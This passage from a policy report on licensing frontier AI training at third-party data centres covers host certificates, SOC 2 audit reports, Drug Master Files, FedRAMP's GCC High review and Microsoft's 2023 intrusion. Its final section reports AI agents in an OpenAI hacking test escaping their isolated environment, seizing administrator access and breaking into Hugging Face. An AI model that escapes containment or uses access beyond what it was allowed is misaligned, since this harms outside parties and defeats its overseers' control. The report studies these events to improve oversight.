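- the government that issued the certificate doesn't own the host or train models there.

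Even then, a certificate would give the least assurance about threats from the government that issued it. Some of the best-qualified authorities belong to intelligence services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. It could judge very well whether a site could resist a foreign state, but no outsider would take its word that the site could resist GCHQ. A national certificate could therefore settle most questions up to SL3, but at SL4 and SL5 the international body would need its own evidence on orders from the host's government.

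The body also needs a company within its legal reach. DORA bars EU financial firms from using a critical supplier based outside the EU unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of being designated critical. The lead overseer can sometimes inspect buildings outside the EU, but only if the supplier consents and the local authority has been notified and doesn't object. Under an international training licence, the host and its government could both agree to inspections in advance, the host as a condition of its certificate and the government through a treaty or an agreement covering the site.

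The January 2025 export rule made a similar link for data centres approved in a single country. These needed an arrangement between their government and the United States, and BIS could revoke their status if either government ended the arrangement. For a training run, the agreement should also set out how to wind down the run if the agreement ends early. If it ended on day 40 of a 90-day run, someone would still have to delete or return the weights while inspectors could enter the site.

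### If the host's government forbids disclosure

Governments restrict what companies may reveal for two reasons. One is to protect ordinary secrets. A host may share its site with a defence agency, or its government may not want floor plans and guard rotas to leave the country. A licensing body can usually work around these restrictions. Its inspectors could read the documents on site, or the two sides could agree on inspectors from a third country. The host could also put the run in a separate hall, so that nobody has to learn about the other tenants.

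An order to hand over a customer's weights and say nothing is much harder to deal with. The host's managers might want to report it, but could go to prison if they did. A certificate that requires the host to disclose government orders "where the law allows" gives no protection in this case.

Some companies have tried to get around such orders with a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have received none, which they stop making if one arrives. A licensing body could ask Host B for such a statement every week. But a court might treat stopping as a forbidden disclosure, or order the host to keep making the statement, and nobody outside would know. The statement could give early warning in some countries, but a reviewer shouldn't count it as a control.

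Developer A would then have to rely on protections that work even if the host has to keep silent, such as holding the keys in another country and setting its own cap on outbound traffic. If a government that the plan must stop could still read the weights, the body should refuse that site for that run. The certificate could remain valid for models that need less protection.

### How a certificate can mislead

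A host might show reviewers its best service and run the customer's work on another one. SemiAnalysis got very different results from two of Azure's environments, which shows how much services can vary within a single provider. Host B could create the same problem by configuring the certified halls correctly and then rushing the next one. Developer A's key service can help by refusing keys to any server that isn't on the certified list. Reviewers would still need to check what attestation can't verify, such as cameras, locks and the people on duty.

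A certificate that was accurate on the day of the test can also become outdated. Host B might later replace its repair contractor, buy a new management tool or sell the building. If the certificate has only an expiry date, these changes might not be reviewed until renewal. It would be better to list events that immediately suspend part of the certificate, such as a new owner, a new chip generation or a new group of remote administrators. The host would then have a reason to tell the licensing body before making the change.

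A shared certificate also concentrates risk. Suppose twenty licensed runs each have a 5 per cent chance of resting on a serious flaw. On average, one run is affected, whether the runs use twenty unrelated hosts or share one. The chance that all twenty are affected is practically zero with unrelated hosts, but 5 per cent if they share a host and the flaw is in its management plane. The shared review may still be worthwhile, because a licensing body can examine one host far more thoroughly than twenty. If that lowered the chance of a flaw from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the average number of affected runs would fall to 0.2, although in the rare bad case every model on the site would still be lost.

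European banks offer some evidence of how problems spread through shared dependence. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* counts 3,383 major incidents, about a third of which had effects across borders. The main causes were system failures and outside events, and the direct effect on customers was generally limited. These figures are better evidence about outages than about theft, which can do the most damage without disrupting any system. A licensing body could limit shared dependence by capping the number of frontier runs that rely on one management plane.

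The final danger is that a host becomes too important to suspend. DORA's authorities choose which suppliers to oversee partly by how hard customers would find it to replace them, and a regulator would find those same suppliers the hardest to suspend. FedRAMP faced some of this pressure when it reviewed GCC High, a Microsoft service that agencies were already using. If twenty runs and much of a country's ordinary business depended on Host C's certificate, a threat to withdraw it outright might not be credible.

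Smaller penalties would be easier to carry out. The licensing body could first stop the host from accepting new licensed runs. It could then require extra protection for existing ones, such as developer-held keys or an inspector stationed on site. After that, it could close a single hall or service. Each licence should specify what happens to a run at each step and how long the developer has to move or delete its weights. If a penalty affects only the host's licensed training business, the licensing body has to weigh the harm to a few developers, not to every shop and hospital that uses the same cloud.

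### The three forms compared

| | Sole application | Co-application | Host certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the host's duties | Its contract with the developer | The licence for one run | The certificate, for every run that cites it |
| Conditions that favour it | The host can't read the weights, or the developer has strong bargaining power | One or two large runs, a host that can read the weights, or a host that competes with the developer | Many licensed customers, standard services and equipment that changes slowly |
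| Speed | Fast to file, but slow if the host resists inspection | Slower, because both companies must agree | Slow the first time, then fast for each run |
| Main weakness | The licensing body reaches the host only through the developer | The host can delay or veto the run | The certified service may differ from the one in use |
| If the host fails | Suspend the run | Penalise the host or suspend the run | Restrict the certificate, which may affect many runs |

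The forms can also be combined. The host obtains a certificate for the controls that stay the same across customers, and the developer leads the application for each run. The host then signs a short annex covering the halls in use, the extra staff, the commands that need the developer's consent and any conflict of interest. The licensing body can enforce both the certificate and the annex against the host, and reviewers don't have to inspect the certified controls again for each run.

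The annex matters most for a host with a motive to steal. A certificate can show that Host B generally separates its hosting staff from its model-builders, but not how Host B will treat this competitor's model or who will approve unusual access while that model trains. For a host with no rival models and twenty similar customers, a standard annex of a page or two might be enough.

### Applying the combined form to the example run

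Host B should apply for a certificate for its four halls while it is still installing the chips. If the site review took 60 days and began only after the machines were ready and the rent of $4.8 million a day had started, Developer A would pay $288 million for idle equipment. An early certificate would avoid most of that cost and give Host B less chance to demand better terms in return for cooperating.

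Host B should still sign the run's licence through the annex. If Developer A returned a year later with a larger model, Host B could cite the same certificate after confirming that the chips, staff and management plane had not changed. The reviewers would then spend their time on the new model and the annex.

Host C can stay outside the licence while it stores only backups that it can't read. If Developer A begins testing readable checkpoints there, a certificate could bind Host C without a full joint application. The certificate would have to cover the exact service and region that Developer A will use. A certificate for Host C's storage, for example, wouldn't cover who can read the memory of its AI servers.

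## Judge safeguards the applicant does not own

Whichever form the licence takes, a reviewer must decide whether Host B's controls work. Developer A can demonstrate few of those controls itself, so the reviewer will receive documents and test results from several parties, some of whom want the run to start. For each item, the reviewer should ask what it proves, what it leaves out and who paid for it.

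### Seven kinds of evidence

The table lists evidence from weakest to strongest. This order is a rule of thumb, since a careful audit can be stronger evidence than a careless government review.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it hides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's statement | What Developer A believes about Host B | Anything Host B did not tell Developer A | Developer A |
| Contract terms | What Host B has promised | Whether Host B keeps its promises | Both companies |
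| Audit report | That an outside auditor tested certain controls over a stated period | Halls, suppliers and dates outside the audit | Host B |
| Existing government approval file | That officials accepted a service for some other purpose | Compromises behind the approval, and later changes | Host B pays the assessor, and taxpayers pay the officials |
| Papers the host files directly | How Host B describes this cluster, in more detail than it would give a customer | Host B's own errors and omissions | Host B |
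| Tests from a tenant's account | What a customer, or a thief with a customer's password, can reach today | Guards, staff, old disks and most of the management plane | Developer A or the licensing body |
| Tests with the host's cooperation | Whether a particular control stops a particular attack | Anything Host B keeps away from the testers | The licensing body, which can charge Host B |

Good evidence supports putting the applicant's statement last. Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes and found that companies' own assessments were not enough. When the US health department began auditing a sample of organisations that had largely assessed themselves, many lacked basic safeguards for electronic health records. A 2019 audit of defence contractors that had vouched for their own security found similar gaps, such as logins that needed only a password. Developer A's statement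 may be even less reliable, because it would describe Host B's systems rather than its own.

Developer A can enforce a contract, but a host can comply with it and still leave the customer exposed. According to *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (Dudley, 2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Microsoft's digital escort programme "was designed to comply with contracting rules" but had exposed his department to unacceptable risk.

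A service with government approval can also be maintained in a way that the customer would reject. FedRAMP had approved Microsoft's Government Community Cloud (GCC) for sensitive but unclassified information, but ProPublica found that Microsoft's staff in China had helped maintain this service too, for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. An approval may also leave out the sites where a company trains its models. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI company Perplexity became the first to complete FedRAMP's new process at Class C. A reviewer could not infer from a certificate like this that a company's training sites are secure.

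The reviewer should also ask who has read the approval file. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined eight cloud systems at four agencies in *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026). Only three of the systems had full continuous monitoring. Most of the agencies had a monitoring plan, but they did not always review the files cloud companies sent them. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, but it shows that an agency can receive a complete file and not read it.

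Documents from the host rank higher because they describe the actual cluster and the licensing body can question the person who signed them, but they are still the host's own account. Tests let the reviewer check the safeguards directly, though each test covers very little. Before Nanos and colleagues could run code across the boundary between two customers, the provider had to set up a second account for them. Tests can also miss flaws. Mitch and colleagues cite research finding that some scanners used to check companies for the payment card industry did not consistently detect known flaws. Before trusting a clean result, a reviewer could plant a harmless fault and see whether the testers find it.

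Even a test with the host's full cooperation depends on the host's honesty. US prosecutors have accused a former Accenture employee of hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from its assessors and telling colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Accenture. Inspectors can reduce this risk by choosing the servers, staff and time themselves. They still need the weaker kinds of evidence to know what to test.

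### How to read a SOC 2 report

An American host that offers an audit report will most likely offer a SOC 2. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules, and the host pays an accounting firm to do the work. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the report includes a statement by the host's management and the accountant's opinion on whether the system description is fair and the controls are suitable. Some reports also contain the accountant's tests and their results. The criteria do not specify an attacker that the controls must stop, so even a perfect SOC 2 report would not place a host on RAND's scale.

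**Design and operation.** A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six to twelve months. Suppose Host B requires a second engineer to approve every firmware change. The design is sound if the rule would stop one dishonest engineer. To judge its operation, the auditor has to check whether a second engineer approved each change in a sample. A reviewer should not accept a Type 1 report as evidence that engineers follow the rule.

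**Subcontractors.** A host's management chooses whether its report includes a subcontractor's controls (the inclusive method) or leaves them out (the carve-out method), according to an AICPA comparison published by the Department of Labor (2022). In a carve-out, the host still has to describe the subcontractor's services and the types of control it expects there, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*. But the auditor does not test those controls.

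The inclusive method is more useful to a reviewer but much less common. The subcontractor has to admit the auditor, provide staff and share responsibility for the description. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* notes that large infrastructure providers with thousands of customers seldom agree to this. If Host B carves out its landlord and its repair firm, the reviewer needs separate evidence for both.

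**Controls the customer must run.** A host's controls often depend on the customer doing something too, such as removing former employees' accounts. Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls*, a study guide, gives the formal name for these customer tasks, complementary user entity controls. Each should have a row in the responsibility matrix with Developer A as its owner.

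An **exception** is a case in which a control did not work as described. The auditor can list several and still give a favourable opinion, so a reviewer has to read the test results to judge how often the control failed, why, and whether a thief could have used the failure. The host usually adds an explanation, which the auditor does not normally test.

**Gaps between dates.** Microsoft issues SOC reports for its Azure cloud twice a year. Each covers the twelve months to 31 March or 30 September and comes out about six weeks later. If Host B followed the same schedule and Developer A began a 90-day run on 1 February, the latest report would already be four months out of date. The next would appear around 12 May, after the run ended on 1 May, and cover only the first two months of training. A report covering April would not come out until November.

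Hosts cover some of the gap with bridge letters. Microsoft issues one each quarter for the previous three months, so the January letter covers the period up to 31 December. Legale's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 Type 2* points out that a bridge letter is a statement by the host's management, not a new audit. It belongs with the host's own papers in the ranking above, and a vague letter deserves less weight than those papers.

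A host's routine for installing updates might cope well during an audit and be overwhelmed a few months later. Dudley (2026), in *Renee Dudley's Techdirt Profile*, reported that Anthropic's Mythos model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April 2026 alone.

### How much to trust the auditor

In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants warned that vendors' promises of faster, cheaper SOC 2 reports could damage quality and objectivity. Some accounting firms now rely on software platforms that collect evidence and help write the report. *SOC Engagements*, a later article in the journal on the ethics of these arrangements, identifies a threat to independence in any deal that limits an auditor's freedom to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

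In March 2026, Delve, a company that sells compliance software, faced allegations about its reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advised Delve's customers to treat a control as unproven if someone had written the conclusions before testing finished. Delve disputed the allegations, saying that customers can choose their own auditors and that the firms in its network are widely used. The advice is sound whether or not the allegations are true.

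Accounting firms check one another's work through peer review. In May 2026, the AICPA told peer reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal whether a firm adapts its work to each client, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Reviewers who see warning signs may compare about five files from different partners in the firm. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not adapt them, the work fails professional standards. A licensing body that receives reports on many hosts could make the same comparison.

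The wording of the tests can also help a reviewer judge an audit report. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025) gives more weight to tests in which the auditor inspected records or repeated a procedure than to those in which the auditor watched or asked questions. It treats generic descriptions of tests as a warning sign. KPMG sells these audits and argues for using large firms like itself, but a reviewer can apply the advice to any firm's report.

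### An invented extract for Host B

Suppose Host B submits a Type 2 report for the twelve months to 30 September, and the run is due to start on 1 February. The report covers halls 1 to 3. It uses the carve-out method for the repair contractor and the landlord's guards. The auditor concludes that the controls operated effectively, and lists these results:

| Control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
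| A second engineer approves each command that restarts or reinstalls a server | Inspected 40 of 18,000 commands | Three had no recorded approval |
| Host B closes the accounts of departing staff within 24 hours | Inspected records for 25 of 61 leavers | No exceptions |
| Failed disks stay locked away until shredding | Asked the site manager | No exceptions |
| Customers can receive a log of administrators' access | Inspected the feature, which customers must switch on | No exceptions |

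Host B explains that a colleague gave the three missing approvals by telephone, and that it has retrained the engineers.

The first problem is the audit's scope. The run will use four halls, but hall 4 opened in November, after the audit period, so the auditor saw none of it and tested neither the guards nor the contractor's 25 technicians.

The approval rule failed in 7.5 per cent of the sample. If the auditor chose the commands at random, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.6 and 20 per cent, or between 280 and 3,700 unapproved commands a year. The telephone calls may well have happened, but nobody can check them now. More importantly, the system carried out the commands without a recorded approval, so a dishonest administrator could also have run commands without one.

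The result for departing staff is better, though less conclusive than it looks. If one of the 61 leavers had kept an account, the sample had a 59 per cent chance of missing that person, because it left out 36 of the 61. The reviewer can settle the point by comparing the list of open accounts with the current staff list.

For the disks, the auditor only asked the manager, so "no exceptions" means that the manager reported no problem. The access log works, but the auditor could not know whether Developer A had switched it on. A reviewer might write this finding:

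For this run, the report supports only one control, the closing of leavers' accounts in halls 1 to 3 until 30 September. Before readable weights arrive, Host B must make the system reject unapproved commands in all four halls, demonstrate this to an inspector, and supply a current list of accounts. Developer A must show that it receives the access log. The review will assume that the storage of failed disks gives no protection.

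The last assumption is tolerable if Developer A encrypts every checkpoint and keeps the keys.

### Drug Master Files

Host B may be unwilling to show a competitor the documents that would fill these gaps. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often faces the same difficulty with medicines. A company that makes tablets may buy an ingredient from a supplier whose manufacturing process is secret. The FDA needs to review the process, but the supplier doesn't want its customer to see it.

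The solution is a Drug Master File, in which a supplier can give the FDA confidential details of its facilities, processes and materials, as FDA's *Guideline for Drug Master Files* explains. It works like this:

1. The supplier sends the file to the FDA. No law requires it to do so.
2. When a customer wants to rely on the file, the supplier sends the FDA a letter of authorisation and gives the customer a copy.
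3. The customer refers to the file in its own application, without seeing the contents.
4. The FDA opens the file and reviews the relevant parts along with the application. It cannot open the file without the letter, according to FDA slides.
5. If the reviewers find a deficiency, they send the details to the supplier. The customer learns only the general subject.

The supplier has to list every company that may refer to the file and the information each may use. It can limit the permission to particular products. It must also give notice of changes, and it can end a customer's permission with another letter, for which there is a template in the FDA's *Withdrawal of Letter of Authorization*. Reviewers use the evidence in the file when an application depends on it. The FDA does not approve the file in its own right, which makes it different from a host certificate.

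A host could file its guard rotas, network maps, firmware records and list of administrators in the same way. One file could serve twenty customers, and none of them would see it. The letter for the example run might read as follows (the wording is invented):

> Host B authorises the licensing body to use sections 2 to 7 of its file to review Developer A's run in halls 1 to 4. Host B confirms that these sections are accurate today. It will notify the licensing body and Developer A before changing anything they describe. It will not withdraw this letter until the licensing body confirms that Host B holds no readable copy of the weights.

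The last sentence departs from the FDA's practice because, if a host could withdraw its file on day 40, the licensing body would have no right to consult the evidence while the weights were on the site. The licensing body would probably also have to make the file compulsory, at least for hosts that can read the weights.

Developer A still could not tell whether the file was accurate or how serious a deficiency was. If the reviewers discovered that some of Host B's remote administrators worked for an unvetted contractor, Developer A might hear only that there was a problem with "remote administration", and it would not know whether to change its encryption, install more cameras or find another host. The reviewers could help without revealing the details by giving Developer A an assumption to work with, such as "plan as if anyone with a management plane account is dishonest".

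Some facts should not go into a secret file. According to FDA guidance, an application for a biological medicine, such as a vaccine, may not rely on a master file for the drug substance or the product itself. FDA's 2024 rule, *Biologics License Applications and Master Files*, allows existing arrangements of this kind to continue for certain older products. For a training licence, the comparable limit would cover facts that Developer A needs to operate its own controls. Developer A can't keep a list of registered chips if the serial numbers are secret, or limit outbound traffic if it doesn't know where the cables leave the building.

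Drug master files are also a less close precedent for data centres than they once were. An archived version of the FDA's *Guideline for Drug Master Files* includes a type of file for manufacturing sites, facilities, operating procedures and personnel, which is almost exactly what Host B would submit. The FDA has since dropped that type. The remaining types mainly cover ingredients, packaging and other reference information, so a licensing body would be extending the idea back to buildings and staff.

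### How Microsoft's GCC High won approval

A confidential file is useful only if the host completes it. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that, according to government reviewers, Microsoft never completed the file for Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a group of Office 365 services for some of the government's most sensitive unclassified information.

The Justice Department evaluated GCC High, approved it for its own use in early 2020 and soon deployed it. An outside assessor hired by Microsoft had also examined it. In April 2020 the service went to FedRAMP for final review. Other agencies could adopt it in the meantime, and FedRAMP's public marketplace listed it as "in process".

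The reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show where information travels and where a system encrypts and decrypts it. Microsoft replied that drawing them for every service would be too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that omitted where encryption began and ended. FedRAMP then supplied a template. According to former members of the team, Microsoft's diagrams were never detailed enough, although Amazon and Google routinely provided the necessary detail.

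A former reviewer told ProPublica that two successive assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get enough information out of Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence, because they might not want to put them in a report for a paying client. FedRAMP later placed Kratos on a corrective action plan, which could have led to the loss of its accreditation.

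In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review. His team had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but still did not have the diagrams. Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted approval. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sat beside Microsoft's representative and criticised FedRAMP's work. Her department was already using GCC High and could not easily stop.

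A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in the summer of 2024. That July, a White House memorandum, *FedRAMP Policy Memo* (Young, 2024), called for FedRAMP to be capable of rigorous reviews. The new team set aside the argument about diagrams and examined only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems, including with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time. Its summary recorded "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", but the team also wrote that refusing authorisation "would impact multiple agencies that are already using" the service. On 26 December 2024, FedRAMP authorised GCC High with conditions and attached a report warning agencies of unknown risks.

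### The replies, and what the case supports

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation throughout and had corrected findings where possible. John Bergin, its representative in the talks, conceded that "there was always something missing", but blamed the lack of a standard for the diagrams. Microsoft also said FedRAMP had never sent it the team's final criticisms. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully examine, and said Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High. It defended the programme's reforms and denied that there is an inherent conflict of interest when companies pay for their own assessments.

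Microsoft also published a reply, *Built on Trust*, in which corporate vice president Paul Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". He wrote that plans to deal with remaining problems are standard in FedRAMP approvals, and that agencies can obtain the complete security file and judge it themselves. Rogers, whom Microsoft hired in 2025, stands by her evaluation, and the company denies that the hiring was connected to her decisions.

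ProPublica drew on internal memos, emails and minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous. The two sides mostly disagree about who was to blame for the missing diagrams and how much they mattered. None of this shows that an attacker exploited GCC High. The 2023 Chinese intrusion that led FedRAMP to take a firmer position involved GCC, the cheaper version.

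The case shows how delay can favour a host. Each agency that adopted GCC High made it harder to refuse, so whatever Microsoft intended, its position improved while the questions went unanswered. The review took 480 hours, or twelve working weeks for one person, over more than three years, so much of that time seems to have been spent waiting.

The missing information also mattered. In 2025 Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that engineers in China serviced GCC High as well. Microsoft's security plan for the department had also left out these engineers, though the company said it had told officials about them before 2020.

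A licensing body can prevent part of this by keeping readable weights off a site until the review ends. It could also publish a sample diagram, which would remove Bergin's excuse, and set a date after which an incomplete answer counts as no answer. But once Developer A was paying rent for idle machines, it might press for approval as the Justice Department did.

Conditions are a weak remedy if nobody later checks whether they are met. By March 2026 FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. A licensing body should make sure it has enough inspectors to check future evidence before it approves a run on the promise of that evidence.

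### What to do when evidence is missing

GAO has a simple rule for its own reviews. If an agency provides no evidence that it follows a practice, or not enough to demonstrate any part of it, GAO rates the practice "not implemented". A licensing body could treat a host's controls the same way, even if the host has an honest reason for withholding the documents. The reviewer would then work through these steps:

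1. Assume that the control fails.
2. Assume the same of every other control that depends on the same people, accounts or equipment.
3. Check whether the remaining controls still stop the attackers that the run's security level covers.
4. If they do, approve the plan without giving any credit for the unproven control.
5. If they don't, decide whether the missing evidence could arrive and pass review before the first readable weights reach the site. If so, make that a condition of starting.
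6. Otherwise, refuse the application for that site.

The second step matters because plans often count several safeguards that can fail together. If three controls each have a one in ten chance of failing and are independent, all three fail one time in a thousand. But if one stolen administrator account can switch off all three, they could fail together as often as one time in ten.

The table applies the steps to the example run, assuming that the licensing body has set SL3.

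| Missing evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Names and employers of people with management plane accounts | Refuse if Host B will not supply them | These accounts reach many servers at once, and nobody can vet an unknown person |
| Permission for inspectors to enter the halls | Refuse | The licensing body could not check any of Host B's other claims |
| A complete map of network connections out of the site | Refuse if the plan relies on a limit on outbound traffic | A thief could use an unlisted connection |
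| Proof that the system blocks unapproved commands | Condition | Host B can change the setting and demonstrate it in a few days |
| Background checks for six new technicians | Condition | Host B can keep them out of the halls until the checks are complete |
| An audit of hall 4 | Condition | An inspector can test the hall before Developer A uses it |
| Proof that the contractor shreds every failed disk | Assume failure | The plan still holds if Developer A encrypted everything on the disk and kept the keys |
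| Proof that the landlord screens its guards | Assume failure | The plan holds if Host B's own staff and locks protect the halls inside the building |
| Proof that Host B's executives would never order a theft | Assume failure | No document could prove it, so the plan needs protections that those executives cannot override |

The same gap can lead to a different decision under a different plan. If Developer A stored unencrypted checkpoints, missing shredding records would become a reason to withhold approval. If Developer A could show that confidential computing worked across the whole cluster, an incomplete list of administrators would be less dangerous, though still a poor sign.

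A condition should name the evidence, the company that must supply it, the person who will check it and a deadline before the weights arrive. "An inspector will watch the system reject an unapproved restart command in each hall by 25 January" would meet this standard, but "Host B will improve its approval process" would not. The licensing body can accept a later deadline only for a control that the plan could do without.

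The reviewer only needs to conclude that nobody has shown the control to work. This doesn't imply that the host is hiding a fault, though hosts may object that it treats secrecy as guilt. The host can still let inspectors examine the control on site, or the developer can change the plan so that it doesn't depend on the control.

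## Keep the division of duties valid during the run

Like a host certificate, the approval of a run can go out of date. Over 90 days, Host B will replace failed chips and install new firmware, and it might move part of the run to a second site. These changes could give access to someone the reviewers never considered, or leave a control with nobody to operate it.

### Changes that need notice, approval or a halt

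FedRAMP faces the same problem with government cloud services. Cloud companies used to need permission for many changes that could affect security, but in February FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that they could notify the government instead. The old procedure had been one of the main reasons companies built separate government versions of their services.

The current rules are in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026). Services that already hold a certificate must follow them from 1 January 2027, with some extra time to adapt.

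| Type of change | Examples | The cloud company's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, updated firewall rules | No notice |
| Adaptive | Replacing a component with a similar one, larger software updates | Notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A new management plane, moving large amounts of customer data to another data centre | Notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again within 5 business days after finishing and after checking the result |
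| Change of certification class | Moving from Class C to Class D | A new assessment |

The cloud company decides the type of each change and keeps records of the decision for FedRAMP. In an emergency, it can make the change first and send the notices later. FedRAMP can require advance approval of changes only under a corrective action plan or another agreement.

These time limits suit a service that operates for years. Thirty business days is six weeks, or nearly half of a 90-day run. A notice that arrives two weeks after an adaptive change would come too late to prevent a theft. The routine category is also too broad for a training cluster, because one new firewall rule could let data bypass the limit on outbound traffic.

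A licensing body could still sort changes by type, but with a test based on how they affect the security of the weights. Notice is enough if Developer A's own protections would hold even against a malicious change. A change needs prior approval if it could let a new person, company or type of machine read the weights. The run should halt if such a change has happened without approval, or if the approval relied on something that no longer exists. The table applies this invented test to the example run.

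| Change | Treatment | Reason or first step |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement chip of the same model | Notice | Developer A must register the chip before it receives a key |
| Security patch for firmware | Notice before installation | Developer A must first add the new version to its approved list |
| New chip generation or management plane | Prior approval | The reviewers have tested neither |
| New subcontractor with access to the halls or the management plane | Prior approval | Host B must vet the staff and pass on its duties |
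| New network connection or firewall rule for the area that holds the weights | Prior approval | It could give a thief a way out |
| Encrypted checkpoint copied to another host | Notice, if Developer A keeps the key | The new host can't read the file |
| Readable checkpoint copied to another host | Prior approval | The new host must first join the licence or hold a suitable certificate |
| Second training site | Prior approval | The reviewers must examine the site and the link to it |
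| New owner for Host B or the building | Prior approval, or a halt if the sale goes through first | The new owner may have a motive to steal, or answer to another government |
| End of a lease | Halt before the last day | Host B may lose the right to guard the halls |
| Loss of the logs that the plan relies on | Halt if the companies can't quickly restore them | Nobody could tell whether a theft was under way |

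Developer A and Host B can foresee many of these changes. If they describe the changes in the application, the reviewers can approve them before the run, and Host B then only has to confirm the date.

### Who watches for intruders

In the example run, no company can see everything an intruder does. Developer A can see training jobs that nobody on its staff started and requests for its keys. Host B can see commands on the management plane, entries to the halls and traffic leaving the building. Host C can see attempts to open the backups. Each company should watch its own systems, but an attack on Microsoft's customers in 2023 shows why a customer also needs some of the host's records.

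In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's Exchange Online service, including the US State and Commerce departments. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business and government accounts too.

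The State Department noticed first, when its security team saw unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June. The next day, a rule the team had written raised several alerts. The rule analysed a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. It had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

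Microsoft initially assumed the intruders had stolen passwords or taken over devices, and took ten days to discover the forged tokens. The State Department knew what was normal for its own mailboxes but couldn't see what was causing the abnormal activity. Only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key, but still did not know the answer when the board finished its review in March 2024. In September 2023 it had said that the key was probably in a file saved during a system crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file, but corrected the statement only six months later, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft's published start date for the intrusion, 15 May, may also be too late, because the standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days.

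Microsoft suspects a link to an earlier intrusion by the same group, though it gave the board no specific evidence. In 2020, Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks and gave one of Affirmed's engineers access to its corporate network. Microsoft believes the group had already compromised the engineer's device and used it to enter the network in 2021. The same could happen if Host B merged with another company during the run, so a reviewer should ask which new staff and devices would gain access.

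Microsoft cancelled the stolen key on 24 June 2023, and the group went back to phishing. The board recommended that cloud companies provide basic audit logs by default at no extra charge. Microsoft had already agreed in July 2023 to give customers more of its logs free. In February 2024 it extended these logs to all federal agencies and raised the standard retention period for customers' audit logs from 90 to 180 days. It later reported that it had moved its signing keys into protected hardware that replaces them automatically. These changes address the logs and the old key, but they don't explain how the key was stolen.

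### What OpenAI and Hugging Face each knew

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each company had information that the other needed, although they were not developer and host in the sense of a training licence. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

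| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in a security test were probing its research network, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required | Nothing yet |
| 5 July | Someone had administrator-level control of an internal server that supplied software packages | Nothing yet |
| 16 July | Hugging Face had suffered a break-in | An autonomous AI system had broken in, but Hugging Face did not know which model it used |
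| 17 July | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data | OpenAI was asking as a possible victim |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity led to the same series of tests, with no apparent link to Hugging Face | The intrusion was over, and its investigation was under way |
| 20 July | Files that the agents had stored elsewhere contained Hugging Face credentials | It had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found OpenAI's server name and the same storage account |

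The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged the next day that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its systems before the two teams made contact.

A shared channel could have brought this forward by at most three days. The companies were already in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI asked about its own data and they apparently did not compare technical evidence. If they had, and if Hugging Face had already found the server name, OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July. Neither company's account gives the date Hugging Face found the name.

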